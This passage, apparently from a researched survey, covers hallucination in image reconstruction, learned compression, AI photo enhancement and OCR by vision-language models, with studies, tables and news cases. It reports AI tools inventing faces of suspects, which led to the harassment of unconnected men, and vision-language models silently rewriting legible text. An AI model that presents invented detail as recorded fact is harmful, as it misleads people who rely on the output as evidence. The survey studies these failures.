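When the forward model is known and linear, a user can also check a detail by hand. The user takes a detail from another image, such as a cyst, removes the part of it that the instrument would register, and pastes the rest into the reconstruction. If the result still looks realistic, it could equally be the true image, so the user can't tell from the reconstruction whether the cyst is there. If removing that part ruins the detail, a consistent program could not have invented or missed it.

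The researchers blurred 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, shrank them to 12 × 12 and trained the same network at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The network trained without noise hallucinated on none of the first 100 test images. No two images in the training collection had the same small version, so every feasible set had one member. The closest small versions were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, and even noise of 0.3 was enough to confuse some of them with each other. The network trained at 0.3 hallucinated on some images, and the one trained at 0.6 did so more often and more severely. The researchers had left all 1s, 3s and 4s out of the training, but this can't be the only cause, since the network trained without noise reconstructed those digits correctly.

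They then shrank two of the false digits, added noise in 50 different ways and ran the network again. Every result was closer to the false digit than to the true one. Repeating the reconstruction would not have revealed these errors. Similarly, scanning a page twice on one of Kriesel's copiers gave the same wrong numbers.

**Brain scans.** More than 16,500 image slices were too few for the automatic search, because even the closest pairs of measurements differed by more than noise. The researchers instead used the manual method, simulating MRI scans taken at eight times the normal speed. They added blood vessels to one scan, removed some from another, replaced a ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) in a third and pasted a cyst into a fourth. All four altered scans looked realistic, but none of the changes appeared in the network's reconstructions, so if a real patient had had that cyst, the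 network would have returned an image without it. They also pasted a mass into a fifth scan, but it would have left a clear trace in the measurements, so a consistent program could not have invented it.

The researchers swapped ventricles automatically to make 2,000 pairs of scans, of which 1,686 met their conditions. For each pair, they measured the network's error against both possible originals and took the larger. This error was rarely as low as the theoretical minimum, half the distance between the two originals, but it was of the same order of magnitude. The network usually drew a ventricle that matched neither scan.

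The researchers used a diffusion model, which builds an image step by step from random noise, to sharpen Sentinel-2 satellite images from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5 metres. They had only 179 pairs of images, but they cut them into more than 160,000 small patches, which were enough for the automatic search. The model's errors reached the theoretical minimum. This suggests that it returned something near the middle of the feasible set instead of a sharp guess, and that generative models do not always produce realistic-looking images.

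In the manual method, changing buildings from good condition to bad left almost no trace in the low-resolution image, so no program could tell which condition was true. Removing a group of houses did leave a trace, so a consistent program would have to show something like houses there.

The patch search probably exaggerates some of the ambiguity because it ignores each patch's surroundings. For example, it can return farmland as an alternative for a patch in the middle of a forest, which the researchers call unlikely but physically possible.

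### Returning many candidates, or none

The theorem about inevitable false details covers only programs whose outputs are realistic and either very stable or both consistent and close together. It does not cover the grey average, which is not realistic. It also does not cover a program that returns both the 6 and the 8, because that program's set of outputs is as wide as the feasible set, and the theorem applies only to sets less than half as wide.

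Such programs have existed since at least 2017, when *Pixel Recursive Super Resolution* described a model that produces a variety of plausible sharp images from one small input. But a list protects the user only if it includes the truth, and a few random draws may miss it. Five draws for the smeared digit all show the same digit about 9% of the time. If the 8 had a probability of 0.02, ten draws would miss it 82% of the time. These figures assume that the program has learned the right probabilities.

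In one satellite test, Iagaru and colleagues gave the diffusion model a low-resolution version of an altered image and collected 11 candidates. All were consistent with the low-resolution version, but their details varied, and none had the details of the altered image. If a user picks one candidate, or a program displays only the first, the result is again a single crisp guess.

The theorem does not cover a program that returns nothing, because it assumes at least one output for every measurement. Such a program adds no false detail, but if it returns nothing for every smear of this kind, it also loses the 60% of readings that the best guess would get right. It also needs some estimate of the ambiguity, and the algorithms can supply only a lower bound. A related choice between guessing and abstaining arises with language models.

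A missing answer must also be recognisable as missing. In Blau and Michaeli's experiment, the program that chose the most probable image often returned a blank square when the noise was heavy. The collection contained real blanks, so the blank square was a realistic output, and usually a wrong one, though a viewer might mistake it for a refusal to guess.

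## How often do learned image codecs change what a picture shows?

A learned image codec follows the same steps as JPEG but replaces JPEG's fixed formulas with neural networks. Hofer and Böhme, in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, compare the two designs. The learned version works like this:

1. An encoder network converts the picture into a grid of numbers, using patterns learned from training photographs instead of JPEG's fixed waves.
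2. The codec rounds each number to a whole number. This is the lossy step.
3. A second network estimates how probable each whole number is, and the codec stores probable values in fewer bits. A value with probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,000 costs about 10.
4. A decoder network draws a complete picture from the rounded numbers.

Suppose the encoder produces 2.4 for a small 6 on a sign and 1.7 for a small 8. Both values round to 2, so the decoder draws the same digit for both unless something else in the file distinguishes them.

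Designers train the networks together to minimise a single total, called the loss. Aczel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Conditional Hallucinations for Image Compression*, use a loss that amounts to

loss = λ × file size + distortion + β × lack of realism.

A larger λ produces smaller files, and a larger β produces more realistic pictures. Suppose a faint birthmark takes 10 bits to store and leaving it out adds 0.5 to the distortion. With λ = 0.1, the 10 bits add 1.0, so training favours a codec that drops the birthmark. The realism term doesn't prevent this, because skin without a birthmark looks just as real.

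HiFiC, a codec from 2020, has an adversarially trained decoder, like the one Blau and Michaeli trained on digits. Hofer and Böhme used HiFiC to compress a photograph from 4.1 MB to 159 kB, or 0.46 bits per pixel. A small row of digits in the photograph stayed sharp but changed from 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. Google's OCR service read the same wrong digits. In a JPEG of the same size, the digits were visibly damaged and hard to read.

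Transmission errors produce a similar contrast. *On the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Image Compression to Bit-Flip Errors* (2026) tested compressed files by flipping random bits, ten times for each picture. When each bit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, about 21% of the JPEG files from a set of 24 photographs would not open. Files from DDCM, a codec built on a diffusion model, always opened. Their pictures looked much more like real photographs than the damaged JPEGs did, but the typical pixel was off by roughly 15% of the full brightness range, compared with 41% for JPEG. DDCM had an advantage in this comparison because its files were about a tenth the size and so contained far fewer flipped bits.

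### What counts as a miscompression

Hofer and Böhme coined the word "miscompression" for a change in the meaning of an image detail after learned compression. They count a change as a miscompression if an observer would describe the detail differently. They looked through 552 images, found miscompressions from all five codecs they tried, and sorted them into three categories.

| Category | What changes | Examples |
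|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Brightness, colour or strength of fine detail | Brake lights go dark; a cross vanishes from a church tower |
| Geometry | Position, direction or proportions | A person's nose and chin point another way; a leaf looks like a crack in the floor |
| Shape | Outline | An 8 on a camera lens becomes a 6; arrows on a traffic light become round lights |

A miscompression in any category gets an extra "symbol" flag if it affects something with a fixed meaning, such as a letter, a road sign or a wedding ring. Even a small change to a symbol can matter a great deal. For example, a round green light usually lets drivers go in any direction, but a green arrow does not.

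CDC, a codec with a diffusion decoder, was more likely than HiFiC to visibly destroy text, so a false reading was less likely. Its decoder starts from random noise, but miscompressions persisted when Hofer and Böhme changed that noise.

### Eighteen thousand annotated errors

In *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression*, Hofer and Böhme (2025) built a dataset called SCLIC to measure how common these changes are. They took 1,563 photographs from three standard collections and chose six codecs, each with a low setting that targeted about 0.25 bits per pixel and a high setting that targeted about 0.75. An ordinary uncompressed colour image uses 24. Two codecs compressed every photograph and the other four compressed half each, which gave 12,504 compressed images.

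Three trained student assistants compared these with the originals over ten months. They could switch between the two versions, zoom in and display a map of the pixels that differed. A decision tree guided them:

1. Has an object visibly appeared, disappeared or changed? If not, they left it unmarked.
2. Does the object carry meaning? A ring missing from a finger counts, but a star missing from the Milky Way does not.
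3. Does the compressed picture contain any sign of the change? If not, they marked it.
4. If there is a sign, would a viewer expect this change, given the quality of the surrounding area? They marked it only if the answer was no.

In one photograph, compression turned a visitor's purple bag blue. The colour helps to identify the bag, and the compressed picture showed no trace of purple, so the labelers marked the change at the third question. The decision tree comes close to a working definition of silent corruption in pictures because its last two questions exclude visible degradation.

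By publication, the labelers had viewed 10,828 compressed images made from 1,363 of the photographs and marked 18,019 miscompressions. The table gives each codec's average bits per pixel and the share of its viewed images with at least one miscompression.

| Codec | Low setting | Images affected | High setting | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, trained on squared error | 0.27 | 47.4% | 1.08 | 3.2% |
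| Hyperprior, trained on structural similarity | 0.25 | 53.6% | 0.74 | 15.2% |
| HiFiC | 0.15 | 69.2% | 0.44 | 23.9% |
| STF | 0.26 | 62.8% | 0.52 | 25.7% |
| CDC | 0.25 | 49.4% | 0.63 | 20.1% |
| JPEG AI | 0.26 | 64.5% | 0.76 | 16.5% |

Hofer and Böhme summarise the share of affected images as about one in two at the low setting and one in five at the high setting. Pooling all the viewed images gives 60% and 18%, so "one in two" slightly understates the rate at the low setting. Affected images had on average between 3.5 and 5.4 marked errors at the low setting, depending on the codec, and between 1.6 and 3.9 at the high setting. These counts are too low for pictures in which many similar objects changed, because the labelers stopped after three of a kind. In one JPEG AI picture, for example, all the red flags had disappeared.

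Codecs trained without any realism term also produced miscompressions. STF was trained on squared error alone, and 62.8% of its images were affected at the low setting. This is consistent with the trade-off between realism and accuracy, because an average of possible images does not always look blurred. If the compressed data leave it unclear whether a patch of wall has a small lamp on it, and lamps are rare, the average of the possibilities is almost exactly plain wall. A codec can therefore silently remove things without being trained for realism, though such training adds false detail as well.

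### How far to trust the counts

The photographs were not a random sample. The researchers first removed 912 that lacked people, text, vehicles, buildings or other suitable detail. If none of those would have contained a miscompression, the shares for all the photographs, including those removed, would be about 38% and 12%. One of the three source collections also contributed only pictures of people, objects, buildings and indoor scenes, so the shares for a typical phone album could be higher or lower.

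Agreement between the three labelers was modest. On 50 images that all three labeled as a check, they scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three found a miscompression in 24% of the images, two did in another 24%, and only one did in another 18%. Each labeler therefore marked 46% of the images on average, but all three agreed on only about half of those. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since people differ about which details matter, and the instructions told labelers to mark a change when in doubt. Participants in a separate user study also rated a selection of the miscompressed pictures as more likely to cause misunderstandings than control pictures.

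The codecs' bit rates differ, so the table doesn't rank them fairly either. HiFiC has the worst figure at the low setting, but it used little more than half as much data as the others. Hofer (2026), in *The Role of Lossy Compression in Digital Image Forensics*, attributes the gap between 3.2% and 15.2% for the two Hyperprior codecs at the high setting to their training data. But the better one used 1.08 bits per pixel while the other used 0.74, and they processed different halves of the photographs. At the low setting, where they used almost the same amount of data, the gap was only about six percentage points.

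JPEG AI's figures come from version 0.7 of its reference software with all optional filters turned off, so the finished standard may do better or worse.

SCLIC has no images from conventional codecs, so it can't show how many of these details JPEG would also have lost at the same file size. JPEG would probably have lost many of them, with more visible damage. Hofer also cites a study by Cardenuto and colleagues in which, at equal bit rates, learned compression reduced the value of medical images as scientific evidence no more than conventional compression did.

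### Lighter skin in compressed faces

Errors that follow a codec's prior can affect some groups of people more than others. Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, tested nine learned codecs on 64×64-pixel pictures of faces. As the bit rate fell, African faces came out with lighter skin, while other groups' faces changed less. The strongest compression was about 0.01 bits per pixel, or roughly 40 bits for an entire face, far less than in SCLIC.

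The usual distortion measures barely showed this bias. Two of the three gave nearly identical results for every racial group, and the third was only slightly worse for African faces. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to recognise traits such as skin type, eye type and hair type, and measured how much accuracy fell after compression in each group. Accuracy on skin type fell sharply for African faces and stayed fairly stable for the others. Accuracy on eye type fell most for Asian faces. Diffusion codecs had the largest bias on skin type and the smallest on eye type, while HiFiC showed the reverse.

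The classifier introduced bias of its own. Blurring the original photographs made it label many of the darkest faces as much lighter. Qiu and colleagues therefore asked people to label faces from one codec at its lowest bit rate. People's ability to recognise the original skin type of African faces fell by 32%. This was a smaller fall than the classifier's, but large enough to show that the codec had changed the pictures themselves.

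More than 70% of the faces in one of the collections were white, which may explain some of the bias. Training on a racially balanced collection reduced the bias at moderate bit rates, but training on a second balanced collection did not help and sometimes made it worse. Even a codec trained only on African faces lightened some of them, probably because skin types within that group are also unevenly represented and the codec favours the most common one. A codec trained only on people with the darkest skin type produced colours much closer to the originals. This confirms the role of the prior, but training specialised codecs is impractical because most face photographs have no skin-type label and a separate codec for every combination of traits would leave little training data for each.

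### JPEG AI in late 2026

JPEG AI is the first international standard for learned image compression. ISO (2025) published its core in September 2025, and ISO (2026) published the file format in April 2026. The JPEG committee's work plan still lists the ISO edition of the conformance tests, which check whether a product follows the standard, as under development.

The JPEG committee estimates that JPEG AI uses about 30% less data than the best conventional standards at equal visual quality, and has demonstrated decoding on a Huawei phone. In February 2026, Hofer knew of no user device with JPEG AI. No consumer product appears in the committee's reports on its April and July meetings, collected in SIGMM Records' *About Antonio Pinheiro*. The reports cover work on energy use, a new systematic evaluation, and making different devices reconstruct exactly the same picture from one file.

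Conventional image formats are still spreading. In October 2026, Google announced that its Chrome browser would open JPEG XL files (Tsai, 2026, *Chrome Supports JPEG XL*). JPEG XL does not use a learned decoder.

Miscompressions in everyday photographs are mostly a future problem, but JPEG AI's intended uses include surveillance and autonomous vehicles. Hofer and Böhme consider learned compression unready for both because saving bandwidth does not justify the risk of wrongful convictions and fatal accidents.

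### Remedies inside the codec

**Using more bits for the whole picture** is the only one of these remedies supported by counts of miscompressions. Raising JPEG AI from 0.26 to 0.76 bits per pixel cut the share of images with a miscompression from 64.5% to 16.5%, but it nearly tripled the file size. If the 30% saving applies here, a conventional codec could match the look of the smaller JPEG AI file with about 0.37 bits per pixel, about half of what the larger one uses.

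**More bits for chosen regions.** JPEG AI can round more finely in some parts of a picture than in others. In the earlier example, steps of 0.5 instead of 1 would round 2.4 to 2.5 and 1.7 to 1.5, so the decoder could tell the 6 from the 8. Tripling the bits for 5% of a picture at 0.25 bits per pixel raises the average only to 0.275. Choosing the right 5% is difficult, because software can find text and faces but is unlikely to find every birthmark or distant lamp. Hofer and Böhme proposed this remedy in 2025 without testing it, and Hofer still listed it as future work in 2026. Because the encoder has the original, it could also decode its own file and compare the two before sending the file.

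**A choice between blur and invented detail.** Aczel and Wattenhofer mention two codecs that let the user choose how realistic the whole picture should be. An investigator could choose a blurrier version, and a holidaymaker a sharper one. Neither Aczel and Wattenhofer nor Hofer and Böhme report testing whether this choice reduces miscompressions. The SCLIC figures suggest that it would help more with false detail than with missing objects, since the codecs trained only on squared error still had miscompressions in 47% and 63% of images at the low setting.

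**Invention that depends on the content.** Aczel and Wattenhofer's own codec, ConHa, makes this choice automatically. They collected 5,408 choices between a blurry and a realistic version of the same image, and trained a program to predict which one people would prefer. People tended to prefer invented detail in grass, cloth and skin, but not in text, small faces or straight lines. The prediction becomes a weight w between 0 and 1 in the loss:

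loss = λ × file size + distortion + β × w × lack of realism.

If the realism weight w is 0.9 for grass and 0.1 for a street sign, realism counts nine times as much for the grass as for the sign. After training, the codec works without such labels and varies how much detail it invents within a single picture. A sign that it can't store accurately should come out visibly blurred.

Forty people made 1,531 comparisons on 32 photographs, and they preferred ConHa to HiFiC at all three bit rates tested. A version of ConHa that used the same average weight for every picture did little better than HiFiC, so most of the gain came from adapting to the content. But the study measured which picture people preferred, not how many details had changed meaning. ConHa freely invents detail in some textures, including skin, so it could still alter a birthmark or skin tone.

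**Training against miscompressions.** Hofer and Böhme also proposed adding a penalty for miscompressions to the training loss. This requires a program that can recognise miscompressions, and they released the SCLIC annotations partly so that other researchers could train one.

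## What does image enhancement add that was never recorded?

A codec's encoder can check its output against the original picture, but an enhancement program has only a poor picture, and usually nobody ever recorded a better one. The program therefore has to make up the missing detail. Fourfold super-resolution makes a picture four times as wide and four times as high, so the program has to produce 16 output pixels for each input pixel. A picture of 128 × 128 pixels (16,384 in total) becomes one of 512 × 512 (262,144).

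Suppose an input pixel is the average of the 16 pixels it covers. If 4 of those are black and 12 are white, the camera records a light grey. All of these patterns produce exactly that grey:

```
 line     bar      dot
 .#..     ....     ....
 .#..     ####     .##.
 .#..     ....     .##.
 .#..     ....     ....
```

There are 1,820 ways to place four black pixels in the square, and they all give the same input pixel. These patterns belong to one feasible set, so shrinking the enlarged picture again would not distinguish them.

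The surrounding pixels narrow down which pattern produced a grey pixel. If the pixels above and below are the same grey and those to the left and right are white, a vertical line is more likely than a bar, though a column of dots would also fit. The result then depends on the program's prior. Bicubic enlargement, the standard method in photo software, only blends neighbouring pixels, so it produces a grey blur. A generative program draws one of the possible patterns sharply, whether or not it is the right one.

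### Three enhanced pictures in the news

Chatbots that edit images are less constrained than this. They redraw the whole picture, and nothing guarantees that shrinking the result would reproduce the input.

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. The next day the FBI released two photos of a "person of interest", and people who found them too blurry tried to clean them up with AI, according to FOX 13's *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of the results on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect". The picture still had the watermark of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. PolitiFact reported that the office later edited the post to say the photo appeared to be AI-enhanced.

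DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared the fake side by side with the FBI's photo and found a watch that the man in the original was not wearing, a gibberish symbol on his cap, a distorted flag on his shirt and an extra person in the background. These errors contradict what the camera recorded, so anyone with the original could find them. The face was harder to check because only one of the six stills that the FBI released before the arrest showed it from the front, and the man was wearing a cap and sunglasses.

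The face Grok invented did the most damage after the arrest on 12 September. Users took its details as accurate and checked the suspect's police photograph against them. When the ears and mouth didn't match, they concluded that the FBI had caught the wrong man.

On 7 January 2026, a federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Videos showed him wearing a mask, which users asked Grok to remove, and pictures of a bare-faced man spread across social media. NPR reported at the time that people then attached a name to the face and harassed at least two unconnected men with that name, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune* and the owner of a gun shop in Missouri. Reporters later used court records to identify the agent as someone else. A blurred image of his mouth would have ruled out some possibilities, but the mask covered it, so nobody could check the lower half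 of the generated face against the videos.

On 24 January federal agents in the same city shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse. Someone enhanced a low-quality frame from a video of the shooting, and Senator Dick Durbin displayed the result on the Senate floor. One of the agents in it had no head. Journalists pointed this out, and Durbin's office said that staff had not realised until afterwards that the image had been edited. The missing head was an obvious error, but many people had handled the picture without noticing it because they were looking at the man on the ground.

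People caught the problems in all three pictures through obvious mistakes, an available original or ordinary reporting. An enhanced photo without such clues would not have made the news, so these cases cannot show how often enhanced photos mislead people.

### Scans that look better and contain new artefacts

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has the same problem in a more controlled form. A scanner can finish sooner by taking fewer measurements, but the image becomes noisier. Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens Healthineers product, applies neural networks several times to the reduced raw data to produce a clean image.

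Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared these accelerated scans with standard ones in *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (2025), and Iagaru and colleagues quote the results. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and it was as good as the standard scan or better in 95.7% of sequences (a sequence is one series of images within an examination). But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had artefacts that the standard ones lacked, often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. If the percentages refer to the same sequences, at least 79% had both good or fair image quality and new artefacts.

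The 84.8% includes artefacts of every kind, not only hallucinations. An artefact can be a streak or smudge that any radiologist would recognise and ignore. In two patients, however, the temporal lobes showed new marks that could have been mistaken for disease, on images that looked slightly better overall than the standard ones. Other sequences from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions. The outlines of the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less distinct on the accelerated scans.

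The problem also occurs outside the brain. *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, a case report from Bern, describes a hip scan in which Deep Resolve Boost made healthy cartilage look damaged. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition to reconstruct scans from reduced data, reviewers found hallucinations even in top-ranked entries. Haller et al. (2025), in *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use*, warn that very high acceleration can make lesions appear or disappear in the image.

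Siemens Healthineers advises its users that noisy regions are no longer obvious after denoising, and that detail may be missing there. On an ordinary fast scan, a radiologist can see from the grain where not to trust the image. The software removes this warning, but it cannot recover all the measurements that the scanner skipped.

Other studies of such software are more favourable. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* had four neuroradiologists rate 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients without knowing which were accelerated. But good quality ratings are not enough to show that the software is reliable, because the scans in the Hakim study also got them. Detection of disease is a better test. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025), three readers examined scans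 of 47 patients, and adding super-resolution helped them detect tumours that had spread to the brain. This shows that a prior can make real lesions easier to see, but the study compared two learned methods, so it does not show what either adds to or removes from a conventional scan.

How often such software hallucinates also depends on the definition. In nuclear imaging, doctors inject a radioactive tracer and a scanner maps where it collects. The DREAM report (2025), a position paper from that field, reserves "hallucination" for realistic but false abnormalities or artefacts fabricated by AI. A false bright spot in the liver would count, but a real tumour that denoising had smoothed away would not, although the patient might be worse off. Haller et al. count both, and so did Hofer and Böhme when they catalogued miscompressions. The narrow definition makes it clearer what a detector of fabricated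 lesions has to find, but a hospital that tracked only such hallucinations would overlook the missing tumours.

### Grading an output against the original

Researchers can measure false detail by degrading a sharp photograph, having a program enlarge it again, and comparing the result with the original. A pixel-by-pixel comparison cannot tell an invented window from a harmless difference in the pattern of leaves, so they need another way to distinguish them.

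In *Hallucination Score*, Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025) always count a detail as a hallucination if it could not plausibly have been present in the low-resolution input. If a detail fits the input but differs from the original, they count it only to the extent that a person would recognise it as out of place. They gave the chatbot model GPT-4o the input, the output and the original, and asked for a score from 1 (severe hallucinations) to 5 (none) with a short reason. They told it not to penalise blur.

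Eleven people scored 276 outputs from three generative programs on the same scale. GPT-4o's scores were typically about as far from the human average as a single person's, so it could serve as one more judge.

The researchers then had it score about 3,000 outputs from each program. It gave one of the two worst scores to 56.5% of the pictures from PASD, 37.9% from SeeSR and 24.9% from StableSR, all of which use diffusion models. It did the same for 19.3% of the pictures from Swin2SR, which is not generative and tends to blur detail it cannot recover. Bicubic enlargement averaged 4.67 out of 5. A standard program that rates an image's quality without comparing it to the original tended to give higher ratings to pictures with more hallucinations, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

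A single score from a chatbot does not show which details lowered it. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, October 2026) splits the judgment into many small questions. It uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text.

1. The model lists things it can see in the original, from objects and lettering to colours and textures, and writes a question with a short answer about each. It does the same for the enlarged picture.
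2. For each question, the method measures how strongly an image supports the answer. This is the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of the answer when it sees the image, minus the same figure when it sees no image.
3. For questions about the original, a drop in support from the original to the output indicates lost or altered content. The average drop is the forward score F.
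4. For questions about the output, a drop in support from the output to the original indicates invented content. The average drop, after subtracting a margin of 0.5 from each and ignoring anything below zero, is the reverse score R.
5. The hallucination score is H = F + R, and a higher value is worse.

Both averages set the contribution of a question to zero if the image it came from supports the answer too weakly.

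Suppose a sign shows a 6 and the program draws an 8. Support for the answer "6" might fall from 3 in the original to −1 in the output, a drop of 4. Support for "8" might rise from 0 in the original to 3 in the output, which leaves 2.5 after subtracting the margin. With ten questions in each direction and no other changes, F is 0.4, R is 0.25 and H is 0.65.

This is a low score. Plain bicubic enlargement got 0.99 on one of the test collections, because blur also makes answers less certain. The average counts the digit as one detail among ten, even if it is the only one that matters to the user. The individual question scores would still show the change, so they are more useful than the total to a reader who cares about digits.

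To test the method, Ryou and colleagues took 90 photographs, shrank them to a quarter of their width and height, and enlarged them with six generative programs. Two hundred people compared the 540 results with the originals, giving each result about 20 ratings. The table shows how well various automatic scores matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Method | Rank correlation with people |
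|---|---|
| VHA+, a small network trained to predict VHA | 0.659 |
| VHA | 0.618 |
| The instructions from *Hallucination Score* | 0.543 |
| A simple request for a rating from 1 to 5 | 0.497 |
| Best conventional measure (distance between CLIP image features) | 0.282 |
| Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | 0.162 |

The third row doesn't fairly test Ren and colleagues' own scorer, because Ryou and colleagues gave the instructions to Qwen3-VL-8B, the much smaller model they used for VHA, instead of GPT-4o. The row does show that asking many small questions worked better with the same model than asking for one verdict. Both directions mattered, since the forward score alone reached 0.516 and the reverse score alone 0.465.

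VHA takes 101 seconds per pair of images on a single graphics card, while VHA+ takes 17 milliseconds. VHA+ is therefore the better choice for scoring large collections, but it returns only a total, so it cannot show which digit changed.

Neither method would have helped the sheriff's office in Utah, because both need the original. The methods are useful for comparing programs before anyone relies on them and for training better ones.

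### What training against hallucination leaves behind

Ren and colleagues used their findings to retrain SeeSR and PASD. GPT-4o is too expensive to run at every training step, so they rewarded outputs for similarity to the original as measured by DINO, an image-recognition network. DINO's measurements agreed moderately with the hallucination scores. They added a smaller reward for image quality to discourage blur. SeeSR's average score rose from 2.99 to 3.85 and PASD's from 2.54 to 3.74, and the pictures stayed sharp.

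SeeSR reached 4.25 without the quality reward and with only DINO's last layer as a guide. But its quality rating fell from 68.7 to 31.7, because it had learned to avoid hallucinations mainly by blurring.

The retrained programs produced fewer details that GPT-4o flagged, but their pixels were less accurate on average. In the sharp version, pixel accuracy fell by 0.66 decibels for SeeSR and 1.03 for PASD, which corresponds to roughly 16% and 27% more squared error.

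In a supplement to the paper, Ren and colleagues concede that their method can reduce only visually implausible hallucinations, and that plausible ones may remain. Their definition of hallucination also largely excludes false details that fit the input and look natural.

This standard is sensible for holiday photographs, since nobody minds if the leaves on a tree have moved. But if training removes melted faces and garbled letters and leaves the believable errors, people using the images for evidence or diagnosis lose the signs that the program was filling in details, as viewers did with the better JBIG2 encoders.

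The training can still help reduce believable errors. It rewards resemblance to the true original, so it can teach a program to read the input more carefully. The instructions to GPT-4o also list seriously wrong text as a severe fault, however neatly it is drawn. But when the input fits both a 6 and an 8, the program can only blur the digit or guess, and the quality reward discourages blur.

Ryou and colleagues similarly retrained a program called VOSR with VHA+. On the collection RealSR, the VHA+ score improved by 31%, but the score from the full question-and-answer method improved by only 7%. On a second collection, the figures were 34% and 5%. Because VOSR was trained on VHA+ itself, much of the larger gain probably comes from learning what scores well on VHA+, and the smaller figures are the better guide to what changed in the pictures. Pixel accuracy also rose slightly on both collections,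 so the gains came without the extra squared error seen in SeeSR and PASD.

### Enhanced images in court

Courts have to decide whether to admit such pictures when no record of the missing detail exists. In *State of Washington v. Puloka*, a murder case, the defence wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that its expert had sharpened with an AI program from Topaz Labs. A King County judge excluded the enhanced version in March 2024.

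The prosecution's video analyst had objected that the enhanced frames contained about sixteen times as many pixels as the source, the same ratio as when each side of an image is enlarged fourfold. The defence expert did not know which videos the program had learned from. Washington's courts apply the *Frye* test, under which a new scientific technique is admissible only if experts in the field generally accept it, and the judge found that forensic video analysts did not accept this one. He also expected the video to confuse the jury and lead to a trial within the trial about a process that outside experts could not review.

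The judge needed to find only that nobody could show which details came from the camera and which from the program, not that any particular detail was false. It seems right to put that burden on the side offering the picture, since it chose the software and is better placed to explain it. But an enhancement can also make real movements easier to follow, and a jury that sees only the dark original may miss them.

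*Puloka* is a trial court's ruling and does not bind other courts. Federal courts and many states do not use the *Frye* test. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the judge asks whether an expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. The rule does not cover a program's output that a lawyer offers without an expert. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment, which would hold such evidence to the same standard. Under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027, so judges in late 2026 still have to rely on the general rules.

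A judge who asks about reliability will want an error rate. Tests such as VHA could provide one for a particular program, but only for pictures like those in the test. Ryou and colleagues made their test pictures by shrinking sharp photographs, whereas the video in *Puloka* came from a bystander's phone.

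## Do models that read pages and recordings copy or rewrite?

Many people who need only the words in a picture run OCR on it to get plain text. Text can't be blurry, so a program that can't make out a character has to return a stray symbol, a plausible guess or a mark that means "unreadable".

Older OCR programs, such as Tesseract and docTR, work mainly from the shapes of characters. When a smudge matches no character well, the closest match is often an odd symbol, so the text looks garbled. A vision-language model writes the text one fragment at a time and favours fragments that are likely given both the image and the words already written.

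Suppose an invoice has a typing error in one word and a smudge over the 6 in the total.

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Printed on the invoice | Amuont due: 1,640.00 |
| Older OCR, if the smudge resembles nothing | Amuont due: 1,&40.00 |
| Older OCR, if the smudge resembles an 8 | Amuont due: 1,840.00 |
| Vision-language model | Amount due: 1,840.00 |

The "&" is visible degradation. The older program's 8 is silent corruption, which a smudge can cause even without a language prior. The vision-language model also guessed a digit it couldn't see, and it corrected a typing error in a legible word. That correction looks harmless here, but a lawyer or historian may need the error preserved.

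### Correcting text that is perfectly legible

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, studied such corrections at Amazon. They took web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters and printed the result clearly on 1,455 single pages. The altered text was the ground truth, so a system that restored the original word made an error. They altered words in three ways:

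- **Scrambling** shuffles the inner letters, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". They did not use this for Chinese.
- **Lookalikes** replace letters with similar ones, as in "stsndord".
- **Random letters** replace the whole word, as in "xkpmewqi".

They tested eight general vision-language models, five that specialise in documents, and two older OCR programs. The general models got a plain request to extract all the text, with no instruction about spelling mistakes. The main measure was the word error rate,

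(substituted words + missing words + added words) / words on the page.

The table shows how many percentage points this rate rose on English pages after the changes.

| System | Type | Scrambled | Lookalikes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Older OCR | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Tesseract | Older OCR | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialised | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
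| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 1.94 | 1.98 | 0.59 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Specialised | 3.42 | 2.48 | 0.76 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 6.90 | 6.77 | 3.21 |

Scrambling changed 7.3% of the English words, so a system's error rate would rise by 7.3 points if it began to misread all of those words and no others. Some of the extra errors were on unchanged words. Qwen3-VL-4B made about seven times as many errors on the unchanged words of a scrambled page as on a clean page, while the older programs made at most 2.7 times as many.

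Not every error was a correction. On scrambled English words, the original, unscrambled word accounted for 59% of olmOCR-2-7B's errors, 27% of Qwen3.5-4B's, and none of Gemini-3-Flash's or the older programs'. Corrections made up a much smaller share of all the altered words. Qwen3-VL-4B corrected up to 10% of those with four to six letters and none with more than seven.

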